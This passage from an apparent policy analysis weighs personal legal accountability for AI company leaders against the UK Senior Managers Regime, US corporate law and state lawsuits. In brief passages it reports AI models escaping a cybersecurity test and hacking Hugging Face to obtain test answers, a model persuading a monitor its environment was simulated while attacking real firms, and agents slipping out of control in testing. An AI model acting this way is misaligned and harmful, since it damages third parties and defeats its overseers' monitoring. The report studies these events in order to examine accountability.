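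Standards also move quickly. Anthropic began running cybersecurity tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 exercises. By 2026 its models could spend more than a day on one exercise. The environment that was adequate for the first tests was inadequate for the later ones, so a leader who approved it once would have had to review it again as the models improved. The UK standard allows for this because it is based on conduct at the time. But a leader might not know what regulators currently expect if official guidance takes a year to write and developers' practice changes every few months.

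Another problem is that the people a policy binds can rewrite it. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" the people making them. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Constantin reported that, according to the August Risk Report, Anthropic's models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

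Anthropic changed the wording to better track the danger it is worried about. Mowshowitz thought the new wording described the main danger reasonably well, but worried that it ignored other routes to a weapon. He expects that if a leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a particular model is about to break it. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made good decisions about what to release.

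A regulator could begin with the version of the rule in force on the day of the decision, which is possible because Anthropic publishes a log of its changes. If the leader had helped to loosen the rule a week earlier, the regulator would also have to treat that change as a decision that required reasonable steps. It would have to ask who proposed the new wording, which models were in development at the time, and whether anyone without a stake in the release had agreed to the change.

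### The argument that rivals would go ahead anyway

A leader who released a risky model might argue that holding it back would have achieved nothing, because a competitor would have offered something similar within weeks. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its pause commitment, adding that careful developers who paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

The argument has some force in deciding whether to release a model, because a reasonable person considers the consequences of stopping as well as those of going ahead. It does not justify neglecting basic controls. No competitor's conduct gave Anthropic or Irregular a reason to leave test machines connected to the internet.

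The argument that the harm would have happened anyway has serious weaknesses as a defence to a charge of misconduct, even when the charge concerns a model release. A UK regulator does not have to show that the missing step would have prevented the breach, so a leader could not rely on this argument. If the law did accept it, five developers could each point to the other four, and nobody would answer for a danger that all five had created. The leader would also need good evidence of competitors' plans, which competitors keep secret.

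Anthropic's rule on marginal risk analysis covers this kind of reasoning. It involves the board and the trustees when a comparison with rivals plays a major role. If the company judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on the comparison, it must also explain how the comparison affected its assessment and what benefits would come from continuing. It also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

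These requirements would help a regulator a great deal because they produce a written argument before the outcome is known and require approval from more people than the two executives who run the process. A leader who followed them honestly would have a respectable defence, but one who, to avoid asking the trustees, claimed that a decision rested on other grounds would have a very poor one.

Anthropic has also made some promises that depend on its rivals:

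- if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead;
- if it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that threshold can make such an argument, it will at least match their overall protection, and will delay its own models until it can.

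Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgement. Neither promise clearly applies when competition is close and some rivals are careless or secretive, which is when a leader is most likely to use the argument about competitors. A regulator could make the argument harder to misuse by requiring the leader to produce the evidence about rivals they relied on. Doubt about what competitors were doing would then count against going ahead.

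### Where judging diligence is not enough

Defenders of personal accountability usually reply to these difficulties that the test is whether a leader was diligent, judged without hindsight, so one who asked the right questions, checked the answers and recorded the reasons has little to fear even if the decision turns out badly. This is convincing for evaluation environments, because the basic precautions were already familiar and an investigator can find out who took them.

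The "reasonable steps" test is less convincing for the newest dangers. A regulator judges a leader's diligence by comparing them with other competent people doing the same job, but there may be only a handful of these people in the world, most of them working for the leader's company or its rivals. Where nobody has yet worked out a sound practice, the regulator would have to invent one after the accident, and the leader could fairly object that this was hindsight.

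The reply also fails when the evidence misleads a careful person. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, its live monitors, which can block a model's actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Another type, which examines a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A leader could have installed that second type, read every report and followed up every alert without learning that the model had attacked real companies, and would probably still pass the test.

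The main problem with the reply is that it addresses fairness to the leader, while the public's concern is the harm. If a diligent leader approves a model that then helps somebody start an epidemic, a regulator might be right to find no misconduct, but that finding would not help the victims. When a decision could have consequences that severe, the law would need limits that apply however careful the leader has been, such as a bar on release until an independent reviewer has examined the evidence.

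## What can happen to the individual when something goes wrong?

A UK senior manager can be fined, lose the job and be banned from working in finance, and the employer may not pay the fine. Regulators have used these powers against few prominent people since 2016, and the largest fine in those cases was for a misleading letter to the regulator rather than poor control of risk. No American regulator has comparable powers over the leader of an AI developer. The company can dismiss its leaders, shareholders can sue them, and state attorneys general can try to hold them personally liable, as Florida did with OpenAI's Sam Altman in June 2026. In many of these cases, though, the company or its insurers can pay.

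### Penalties in UK finance

The mildest penalty is public censure, in which the FCA or PRA publishes a statement of the person's misconduct. Fines have no legal maximum. The FCA usually starts with 0% to 40% of what the person earned from the job during the breach, depending on how serious it was. It then adjusts the figure for the person's behaviour and for deterrence, and takes off up to 30% for an early settlement.

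The regulators can also suspend a manager's approval for up to two years or restrict what the manager may do. Withdrawing an approval ends one job at one firm, but a prohibition order can bar a person from some or all regulated work at every firm. To make an order, the regulator has to show only that the person is not fit and proper. The order usually has no end date, though the person can later ask the regulator to lift it, and breaching it is a crime. For a highly paid banker, the lost earnings can far exceed any fine. A manager can contest any of these penalties in the Upper Tribunal.

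Parliament also made it a crime for a senior manager to take a decision that causes a bank to fail. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. The prosecution must prove that:

- the manager took the decision, or failed to try to stop it, while aware that it might bring the institution down;
- the manager's conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that position;
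- the decision did cause the failure.

The offence would not cover TSB's disastrous computer migration, because the bank survived. A manager who never noticed the danger would not be guilty either, however foolish the decision. The offence came into force in March 2016, and there have been no publicly known prosecutions.

The FCA forbids a firm to pay a fine it has imposed on a current or former member of staff, or to arrange or claim on insurance that would cover the fine. The PRA has similar rules. Insurance can still pay for the person's lawyers, which matters because a contested case can last for years. The person must therefore bear the fine, though a candidate can still ask for higher pay in advance because the job is risky.

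### How often regulators have used these powers

By the end of June 2025, a little over nine years after the regime began, the best-known decisions under its conduct rules were five penalties against four people.

| Date | Person | Subject | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | Trying to identify a whistleblower | £642,430 |
| April 2023 | Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB | Oversight of a supplier | £81,620 |
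| October 2024 | Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise | Not telling the FCA about a tax penalty | £350,000 |
| April 2025 | Iain Hunter, former chief executive of Wyelands Bank | Control of the bank's risks | £118,808 |
| June 2025 | Jes Staley | A misleading letter to the FCA | About £1.1 million |

This count is incomplete, because the FCA has also banned advisers and owners of small firms, often for conduct that began under older rules. Even so, the number is very small compared with the 5,264 applications that the FCA approved in the 2024–25 financial year alone. Only Abarca and Hunter were fined for how they had controlled risk, and their fines totalled about £200,000. Staley's two fines totalled about £1.75 million.

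### Jes Staley's two cases

In June 2016 Barclays received an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit and Staley's part in hiring him. Staley asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written it. They failed to identify the writer, but the FCA and PRA found that Staley had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence. The letter was partly about him, so he had a conflict of interest and should have left the matter to others. The regulators did not find that he lacked integrity. He kept his job, but Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000.

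The later case began in 2019, when the FCA asked Barclays about Staley's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. Barclays replied, in a letter Staley had approved, that the two men did not have a close relationship and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank in 2015. But Staley had described Epstein in emails as a cherished friend, and they had been in touch in the days before Barclays announced his appointment. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in finance. He challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, which upheld the ban in June 2025 but reduced the fine.

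The first case was about the treatment of a whistleblower and the second was about candour with a regulator. Neither was about whether Barclays had lent recklessly or run unsafe systems. Investigators can prove misconduct of this kind from a letter and a few emails, but to prove poor risk control they must establish what a competent manager would have done. An AI regulator with the same powers would probably also find it easier to punish an officer who hid a failed test than one who interpreted an ambiguous test result too generously.

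### Dismissal by the company

An AI developer can dismiss its responsible officer or chief executive, withhold unpaid bonuses and negotiate the terms of departure. Someone with valuable unvested shares can lose a lot of money this way. But the company decides whether to act, and a dismissed executive can soon join a rival, whereas a UK prohibition order applies to the person at every regulated firm.

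The most powerful people are the hardest to dismiss. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. Whether or not the board was right about Altman, the episode shows how much a company's directors can depend on the person they are supposed to supervise.

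### Shareholder suits over failed oversight

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so Delaware law determines what their leaders owe the company. A 1996 court decision about the healthcare company Caremark established that directors must try in good faith to oversee the business. They breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

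This standard is much easier for a director to meet than "reasonable steps". The shareholder has to show bad faith, so a clumsy or incomplete reporting system is not enough for liability. Some cases still get past the first stage. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. Food safety was the company's most important risk, yet the board had no committee or regular process for discussing it. A frontier developer whose board never discussed dangerous abilities in its models would face a similar argument. That argument would be harder to make against OpenAI, which has a safety committee, unless the directors had received clear warnings and done nothing.

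In 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that officers have this duty too, in a case where shareholders accused McDonald's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must watch for serious problems in the areas they run and report them upward. On this reasoning, Anthropic's RSO could face a claim for knowingly keeping evidence of a serious breach from the chief executive and the board.

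These suits give the public limited protection. The claim belongs to the company, so any money goes to the company and not to the people it harmed. A shareholder usually has to persuade the court that the directors cannot fairly decide whether to sue. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for taking business risks that break no law. Statutes such as SB 53 therefore help shareholders too, because a developer that breaks its own published framework breaks California law.

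Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can also sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A listing would therefore let many more Anthropic investors bring this claim. Members of the public cannot bring it, even though the company is meant to benefit them.

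### Misleading investors

When a developer sells shares to the public, every director, and each senior executive who signs the registration statement, can be personally liable if the statement contains an important falsehood. An individual has a defence if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. After the listing, the chief executive and finance chief must certify the company's regular reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also ask a court to bar executives who commit fraud from running listed companies.

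Securities law is the closest American equivalent to the signed duties of a UK senior manager, but it protects investors. If Anthropic's leaders told investors that the company had working safeguards when they knew it did not, they could be liable for the investors' losses. If they disclosed that a model was dangerous and released it anyway, securities law would have little bearing on the decision. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, draws the same contrast between an executive who misstates revenue and one whose decisions contribute to a suicide or a large cyberattack.

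### What the company can pay for

American securities rules require a company that wants to sell shares to describe how it indemnifies its directors and officers, so a registration statement such as Anthropic's is a good place to look for these promises. Delaware law limits what Anthropic and OpenAI's business can put in their charters.

A charter can include a liability waiver that protects directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness, even gross carelessness. Since 2022 Delaware has allowed a similar waiver for senior officers, but it does not apply to claims brought by the company or on its behalf. No waiver can cover disloyalty, bad faith or deliberate lawbreaking, so it would not protect against a successful oversight claim. The waiver also has no effect on a suit by a state attorney general or an injured member of the public. In a public benefit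 corporation, Delaware law does not treat a failure to balance profit against the public benefit as bad faith or disloyalty for these purposes unless the charter provides otherwise.

Indemnification covers much more. If an outsider sues, the company may pay the person's legal costs, damages, settlements and fines, provided that the person acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests. It can also pay the lawyers during the case. If the suit is brought on the company's own behalf, the company can normally reimburse only legal costs, but insurance can cover the rest. When Boeing's directors settled an oversight claim in 2021 over two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

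The SEC's position is that companies cannot enforceably indemnify people for liabilities under the Securities Act, which governs public share sales. No comparable rule stops an AI developer from indemnifying an executive who released a dangerous model in good faith. A British bank could not reimburse an executive for a regulator's fine in a similar case.

### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

Florida sued Altman and five OpenAI entities on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) asks the court to hold Altman "personally liable" for what it calls reckless and wilful conduct. The state alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and addicted children, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. According to PPC Land (2026), the ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation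 and public nuisance, and the state seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

American courts do not usually hold executives liable for a company's wrongs merely because of their position, so Florida's case against Altman depends on his personal involvement. The state alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment, and that he personally chose which features went into production. Florida also has to persuade the court that it has jurisdiction over Altman, who lives in California.

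If the theory succeeds, it could discourage executives from getting involved in safety decisions. An executive who reads the safety evidence and signs off each release leaves a record of involvement, while one who stays away from the details is harder to sue. The 2013 Commission suspected that British bankers had avoided the details for the same reason. The Senior Managers Regime reduces this incentive because managers answer for their area whether or not they took part in a particular decision.

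### Eight more states and California

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) describes OpenAI as the target and mentions no executive among the defendants. The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. The states filed separate suits but coordinated them and share the same counsel, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in them.

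California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The defendants therefore include the nonprofit, but no executive and no member of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the models that had escaped from OpenAI's cybersecurity test used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the models were trying to get the test answers, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

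Bonta argues that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. He says OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. OpenAI could have given both figures honestly if it defined a reportable incident more narrowly in public. A court would then have to find out who chose that definition and why.

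In a British case, a regulator could put those questions to the senior manager responsible for the company's disclosures, who would have a personal duty to be open. California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. Bonta is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted only the 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe about $400,000, but it might count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled.

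An order against OpenAI could still affect its leaders indirectly. American courts can punish a company officer for contempt if the officer knows about an injunction and helps the company defy it. This gives executives a personal reason to comply, but only after a court has acted. Other states may follow California. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that he had joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack.

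### Executives in the food and drug industries

American food and drug law goes further than the Senior Managers Regime in one respect, because an executive can be convicted without proof that they knew about the offence. Under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, the government must prove that the company broke the law and that the executive had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it. The Supreme Court established the principle in 1943 and confirmed it in 1975 in a case against John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets.

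Inspectors found rodents in an Acme food warehouse in Baltimore, and found them again when they returned months later. Park said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted and, after learning of the inspectors' complaint, had checked that the right manager was dealing with it. The jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. An executive can avoid conviction by showing they were powerless to prevent the violation, but sensible delegation is not a complete defence, so John Pottage of UBS might well have lost under this rule.

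The court fined Park only $250, but later penalties were much heavier. Three executives of Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty in 2007 to misdemeanours over the company's misleading marketing and paid $34.5 million between them. The government also excluded them from work connected with federal health programmes. A court sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran a company whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak, to three months in prison each, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

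The best argument for the doctrine is that it gives executives a reason to look for trouble, since ignorance will not protect them. Prosecutors also have a simpler case than if they had to argue about what a competent manager would have done. The main objection is that the doctrine is unfair, because a person can face prison over something they neither intended nor knew about, which criminal law usually avoids. It could also deter the people best suited to a job such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, especially if the officer took the blame while the chief executive controlled the budget.

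Tsetis, who co-founded the hair growth supplement company Nutrafol and has invested in Anthropic and xAI, argued in Fortune in October 2026 that AI leaders need personal legal accountability. He writes that his own legal responsibility for customers' safety kept him awake at night, which was good because it made him worry about dangers missing from the checklist. It also made him want to hear bad news early and made him willing to slow down. In his view, fines are just another expense for AI companies, while their leaders can make billions from risky decisions without risking anything themselves.

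His proposal is narrower than the food and drug rule. He would punish executives for knowingly releasing systems that pose serious risks, underfunding safety teams or ignoring their warnings, and hiding problems from regulators or the public, but not for every failure. Knowledge would therefore matter in most of his examples, whereas prosecutors did not have to prove it against Park. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. His own experience is weak evidence that the threat works in general, since a careful founder might have run the business the same way without it. But he did accept such a job, which counters the claim that no capable person would.

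The responsible corporate officer doctrine needs an underlying offence, so Congress could not simply extend it to AI. Food law forbids shipping contaminated food, and inspectors can check a warehouse for rodents. No equivalent law defines when a frontier model is too dangerous to release. Legislators could more easily begin with specific offences, such as running dangerous tests on machines with an open internet connection or giving officials false test results.

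### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, a day after a Senate hearing on AI agents that attack other people's systems. The bill responds to a gap in the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires prosecutors to prove that the person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, says he would not consider charges under the present law for these attacks by AI agents.

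Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a criminal indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks existing law may apply to repeat offenders. Kajunju would expect the first company whose agents did this to claim surprise, but not a company whose agents had done it three or four times.

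The bill would amend the hacking law and treat two groups differently, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*:

- an operator, who runs an agent, would be criminally and civilly liable for knowing that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage;
- a developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

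Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against both. The test for developers resembles the British "reasonable steps" standard, because it depends on what the company should have done and does not require anyone to have intended a break-in. The test would fit the Hugging Face attack well, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills at the time and could hardly deny knowing about them. But "should have known" is a low threshold for a crime, and a small developer might not know which safeguards a jury would consider reasonable.

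Murphy said that executives as well as companies must face punishment, and that executives might go to prison if their products caused damage. The reported terms make "developers" and "operators" liable, but do not require a company to name the person in charge of containing its agents. To convict an executive, prosecutors would still have to establish who had decided what. A statement of responsibilities is meant to remove that difficulty.

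Other proposals would shift the cost of accidents regardless of fault. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for serious injuries or deaths linked to an AI cyberattack. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. These rules would do more for victims than banning an executive, but the company would pay rather than the executive.

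The Trump administration also favours liability, but mostly under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubted whether existing law was strong enough, and that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user should pay. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), and most Republicans at his hearing put more weight on competing with China.

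## Has the senior managers regime changed how banks are run?

The Senior Managers Regime has made it clearer who is responsible for what inside British banks. Managers, their employers and their supervisors mostly agree on this, and researchers have found a similar effect in Australia, which introduced its own version in 2018. There is much less evidence that banks now fail less often or treat customers better. Most studies of the regime report opinions of it, and many of those opinions were given to the regulators who run it.

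### The PRA's 2020 evaluation

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) assessed whether people were taking more responsibility for their actions, and whether firms and regulators found it easier to hold them to account. Officials examined regulatory records, surveyed the PRA's own supervisors, interviewed people who worked with the regime, and sent a voluntary questionnaire to 140 banks and insurers, of which 120 replied. At each firm, the senior manager in charge of implementing the regime answered one part and the team that administered it answered another.

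Among the senior managers, 94% thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better, and 96% of the teams agreed. A smaller share of the senior managers, 83%, saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, while 14% saw no change. The 83% figure is probably more reliable than the 94%, because people know more about their own office than about a whole industry.

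Some 94% of firms said the regime had improved handovers between managers, and 79% said it had made the board's responsibilities clearer. Only 47% said it had improved their whistleblowing procedures.

The surveyed firms were answering the authority that approves their managers and can fine them. A bank that reported no change might also have seemed to admit implementing the rules badly. The PRA acknowledged the problem and advised caution. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* also objects that the survey covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. The sample size matters less, because a balanced sample of 120 firms can represent 1,500 fairly well, and firms in a larger sample would have had the same reason to please the regulator. Reid's interviewees all asked to remain anonymous because the subject was so sensitive.

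About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said in 2019 that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. They had an interest in the regime because it gave them new powers, but nearly a third did not report this benefit, even to their own employer. The PRA's letters to firms are better evidence of a change in practice. After important meetings, the PRA increasingly writes to ask firms which senior manager will deal with a particular risk.

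The PRA also used an annual Banking Standards Board survey, which asks employees of member firms whether their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is the most useful survey result in the evaluation, because staff were describing their bosses, not reporting to the regulator. The rise is modest, though, and the group of staff surveyed widened over those years.

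### Discipline and pay

If managers had become more answerable inside their own firms, disciplinary records might show it. A firm has to notify the regulator when it formally warns, suspends, dismisses or cuts the pay of someone for breaking the conduct rules. In the regime's first four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, who held about 7,850 posts between them, and 104 about certified staff. The PRA thought these numbers looked modest.

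Firms also reported nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut the variable pay of somebody responsible. The PRA could not confirm that the regime had added to these cuts, because its pay rules predated the regime. The small number of notifications is odd given the hundreds of pay cuts, although the periods differ and a bank can cut a bonus after a bad result without finding that anyone broke a rule. Some firms may have dealt with misconduct in ways they did not think they had to report.

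### What the industry and its critics told reviewers

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions in 2019 and described "a meaningful and tangible change in culture, behaviour and attitudes towards risk", according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. UK Finance has an interest in reporting that bankers have improved. It also reported less evidence of change among other staff, a result that is more credible because it does not serve that interest.

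The FCA interviewed 45 people at 15 firms for its own review in the same year, according to Worksmart's *FCA's SMCR Stocktake Report*. The review's findings came only from interviews. PAM Insight's *Senior managers regime sparked fear among staff* reports that some firms described an initial "culture of fear" that had since largely faded.

In 2023 the Treasury asked a wider group for evidence on whether the regime was meeting its aims. It received 83 responses. According to the UK government, over two thirds of respondents thought the regime had succeeded, and all of these said it had improved governance and clarified senior leaders' responsibilities. Most of the organisations that replied were financial firms, trade bodies or their advisers. They had a reason to complain because the review might lead to lighter rules, so their praise is more credible than the answers to the PRA's survey.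 But banks that wanted less paperwork may also have praised the regime's principle to make their requests for changes more persuasive.

Several respondents even credited the regime with helping the Treasury to manage the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. This claim is hard to accept, because the rescue of the bank's British arm depended mainly on finding a buyer over a weekend. Supporters of a rule may credit it with good outcomes that had other causes.

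The Transparency Task Force, a campaign group, was less impressed. Its *TTF response to HM Treasury consultation on SMCR* (2023) answered "No" to the question about the regime's success. The group thought regulators had enough powers but were reluctant to use them, and that nobody could hold the regulators to account for this. The legal scholar Eleanore Hickman was similarly critical but milder. In *Reforming Bank Culture* (2023), she judged the regime suitable for its purpose in principle but inadequate in practice.

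### Australia's similar regime

Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime applied to large banks from July 2018 and to other deposit-taking institutions a year later. Like the British rules, it made named executives accountable for parts of the business. APRA, the country's prudential regulator, reviewed three of the largest banks and concluded that the regime had made individual accountability clearer, but APRA ran the scheme it was assessing.

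Independent researchers reached a similar view. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews across 15 organisations, speaking to accountable executives and the people who reported to them. Executives felt more accountable, which made them more active and careful in managing risk. According to Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*, directors and internal checkers also found their jobs easier because they could tell who was responsible when something went wrong. The benefits varied from bank to bank.

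The Australian evidence is stronger than the British surveys, because the researchers did not supervise the banks and subordinates could contradict an executive's flattering account. But the researchers did not measure losses or customer complaints. Australian banks were also facing a royal commission on misconduct in 2018, and its public hearings could have made executives more careful even without a new regime.

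### Comparing banks inside and outside the regime

The regime's effect is hard to measure statistically because every UK bank entered it on the same day in March 2016, so there are no similar UK banks outside it to compare. Banks elsewhere in Europe would be the natural comparison, but Britain voted to leave the EU three months later, which affected UK banks in many other ways.

A comparison of UK banks before and after 2016 would also include the effects of other reforms. By the regime's third anniversary, UK banks held ten times more of the highest-quality capital than before the financial crisis and twice as many liquid assets, according to UK Finance's *SMCR*. Banks with that much more capital would survive larger losses even if their managers had not changed. The later extensions of the regime do not help much to isolate its effect either, because insurers already had a similar scheme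 for their senior managers when they joined, and most other firms joined just before the pandemic.

No published study appears to overcome these problems for the Senior Managers Regime. The nearest one concerns bankers' pay. EU rules had capped bonuses relative to fixed pay, and UK regulators removed the cap on 31 October 2023. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) uses hand-collected pay data to show that the cap had restricted UK banks. On average it had not restricted banks in the EU, so those banks could serve as a comparison.

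Yerramilli (2025) reported no significant rise in UK banks' credit risk or in their risk of extreme losses after the cap ended. Their borrowing relative to capital did rise significantly, as did the tendency of their shares to move with the market. Yerramilli suggested that tighter regulation since the crisis might be limiting the risks executives and traders could take. The Senior Managers Regime is one of several rules that could have had this effect, and the study was not designed to separate their effects.

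Earlier research gives some reason to expect that rules aimed at individuals could matter. Hagendorff, Saunders and colleagues (2017) found that managers' personal styles explain substantial differences in risk and performance between banks, while pay and other visible characteristics explain little. This supports supervising what particular people do in their jobs, but it also means a regulator will struggle to predict from a candidate's record who will run a bank dangerously.

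### Two explanations for the small number of penalties

By July 2025 the FCA had opened 98 investigations under its conduct rules. These had led to eight fines, 22 were still open, and some other penalties were open to appeal. In 2020, when regulators had penalised only one person under the regime, an article in the Law Gazette's *The low down* raised the question of whether the deterrent had worked or misconduct and slack controls were continuing unpunished.

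| Subject | If the regime deters managers | If enforcement is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at banks | Serious breaches become rarer | Banks keep breaking rules, but their managers seldom pay |
| Investigations | Regulators open few, because they find little to investigate | Regulators open many, which take years and end without a penalty |
| Discipline inside firms | Firms act early and report it | Firms report very little |
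| Managers' attitudes | Managers remain careful about their own liability | Managers relax as the years pass without cases |

Several facts fit the second explanation. The FCA found plenty to investigate, and respondents to the regulators' 2023 discussion paper complained that cases took too long. Firms reported little discipline, and managers' early fear faded. However, an investigation may end without a penalty because it found that the manager took reasonable steps. The fear may also have faded because managers learned what the rules required, which is how the PRA interpreted it.

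There is evidence for deterrence too. *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) draws on interviews with senior people in the industry eight years after the regime began. Some still described managers who consulted lawyers and avoided risk because they feared personal liability, which suggests that at least some took the threat seriously. The interviewees disagreed about whether the small number of cases meant that the regime was failing.

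Delay explains part of the shortage of enforcement cases. Since 2022 the FCA has imposed 26 sanctions on individuals for misconduct that fell under the older Approved Persons Regime, so cases about recent conduct may still be coming. The PRA also regards the regime mainly as a tool for supervisors. If a named manager fixes a weakness at a supervisor's request, the regime has worked without producing an enforcement case.

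Figures on failures at banks would help most in choosing between the explanations, but they are hard to interpret. Fewer fines could mean that banks were behaving better or that the regulator was looking less closely. A researcher would need a measure that does not depend on the regulator's effort, such as customer complaints or service failures, and would still have to allow for the other reforms.

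### What the regime costs

Beyond the yearly bill of roughly £430 million, firms complain mostly about paperwork, approvals and recruitment, and the evidence for these complaints varies.

**Paperwork and caution.** Half the firms in the PRA's survey thought the regime had made the industry more averse to risk, and some blamed uncertainty about what they needed to document. Respondents to the Treasury also said that unclear guidance led firms to do more than the rules required. Hickman and Brener heard about a "cover your back" mentality, and in Australia the burden of documenting reasonable steps was the most common complaint. More caution can be useful, since reckless lending helped to cause the crisis that preceded the regime. It becomes harmful when managers write records to protect themselves and make no better decisions as a result. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial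 firms* (2022) warns that firms may come to mistake compliance with the regime for a sound culture.

A third of respondents to the Treasury said that delays in approving senior managers had made Britain less competitive, though the delays have since eased. The Association of Financial Mutuals' *AFM response to PRA and FCA on SMCR* (2023) took a position typical of the industry. It supported the regime's broad aims and opposed wholesale change, but reported continued problems with approvals. Hickman and Brener found that candidates from abroad or from less regulated industries often faced long waits.

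The main fear before the regime began, that people would be reluctant to take senior posts, has the least support. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said that the regime had not made any senior post hard to fill. A few had trouble recruiting heads of operations and chief risk officers, and a few thought interest in non-executive director posts had fallen. Hickman and Brener's interviewees did not support reports that candidates demanded "danger money", and the Australian researchers found little evidence of recruitment problems. But firms may not know about people who never applied, and the PRA lacked the data to test whether the regime had discouraged candidates from outside British finance.

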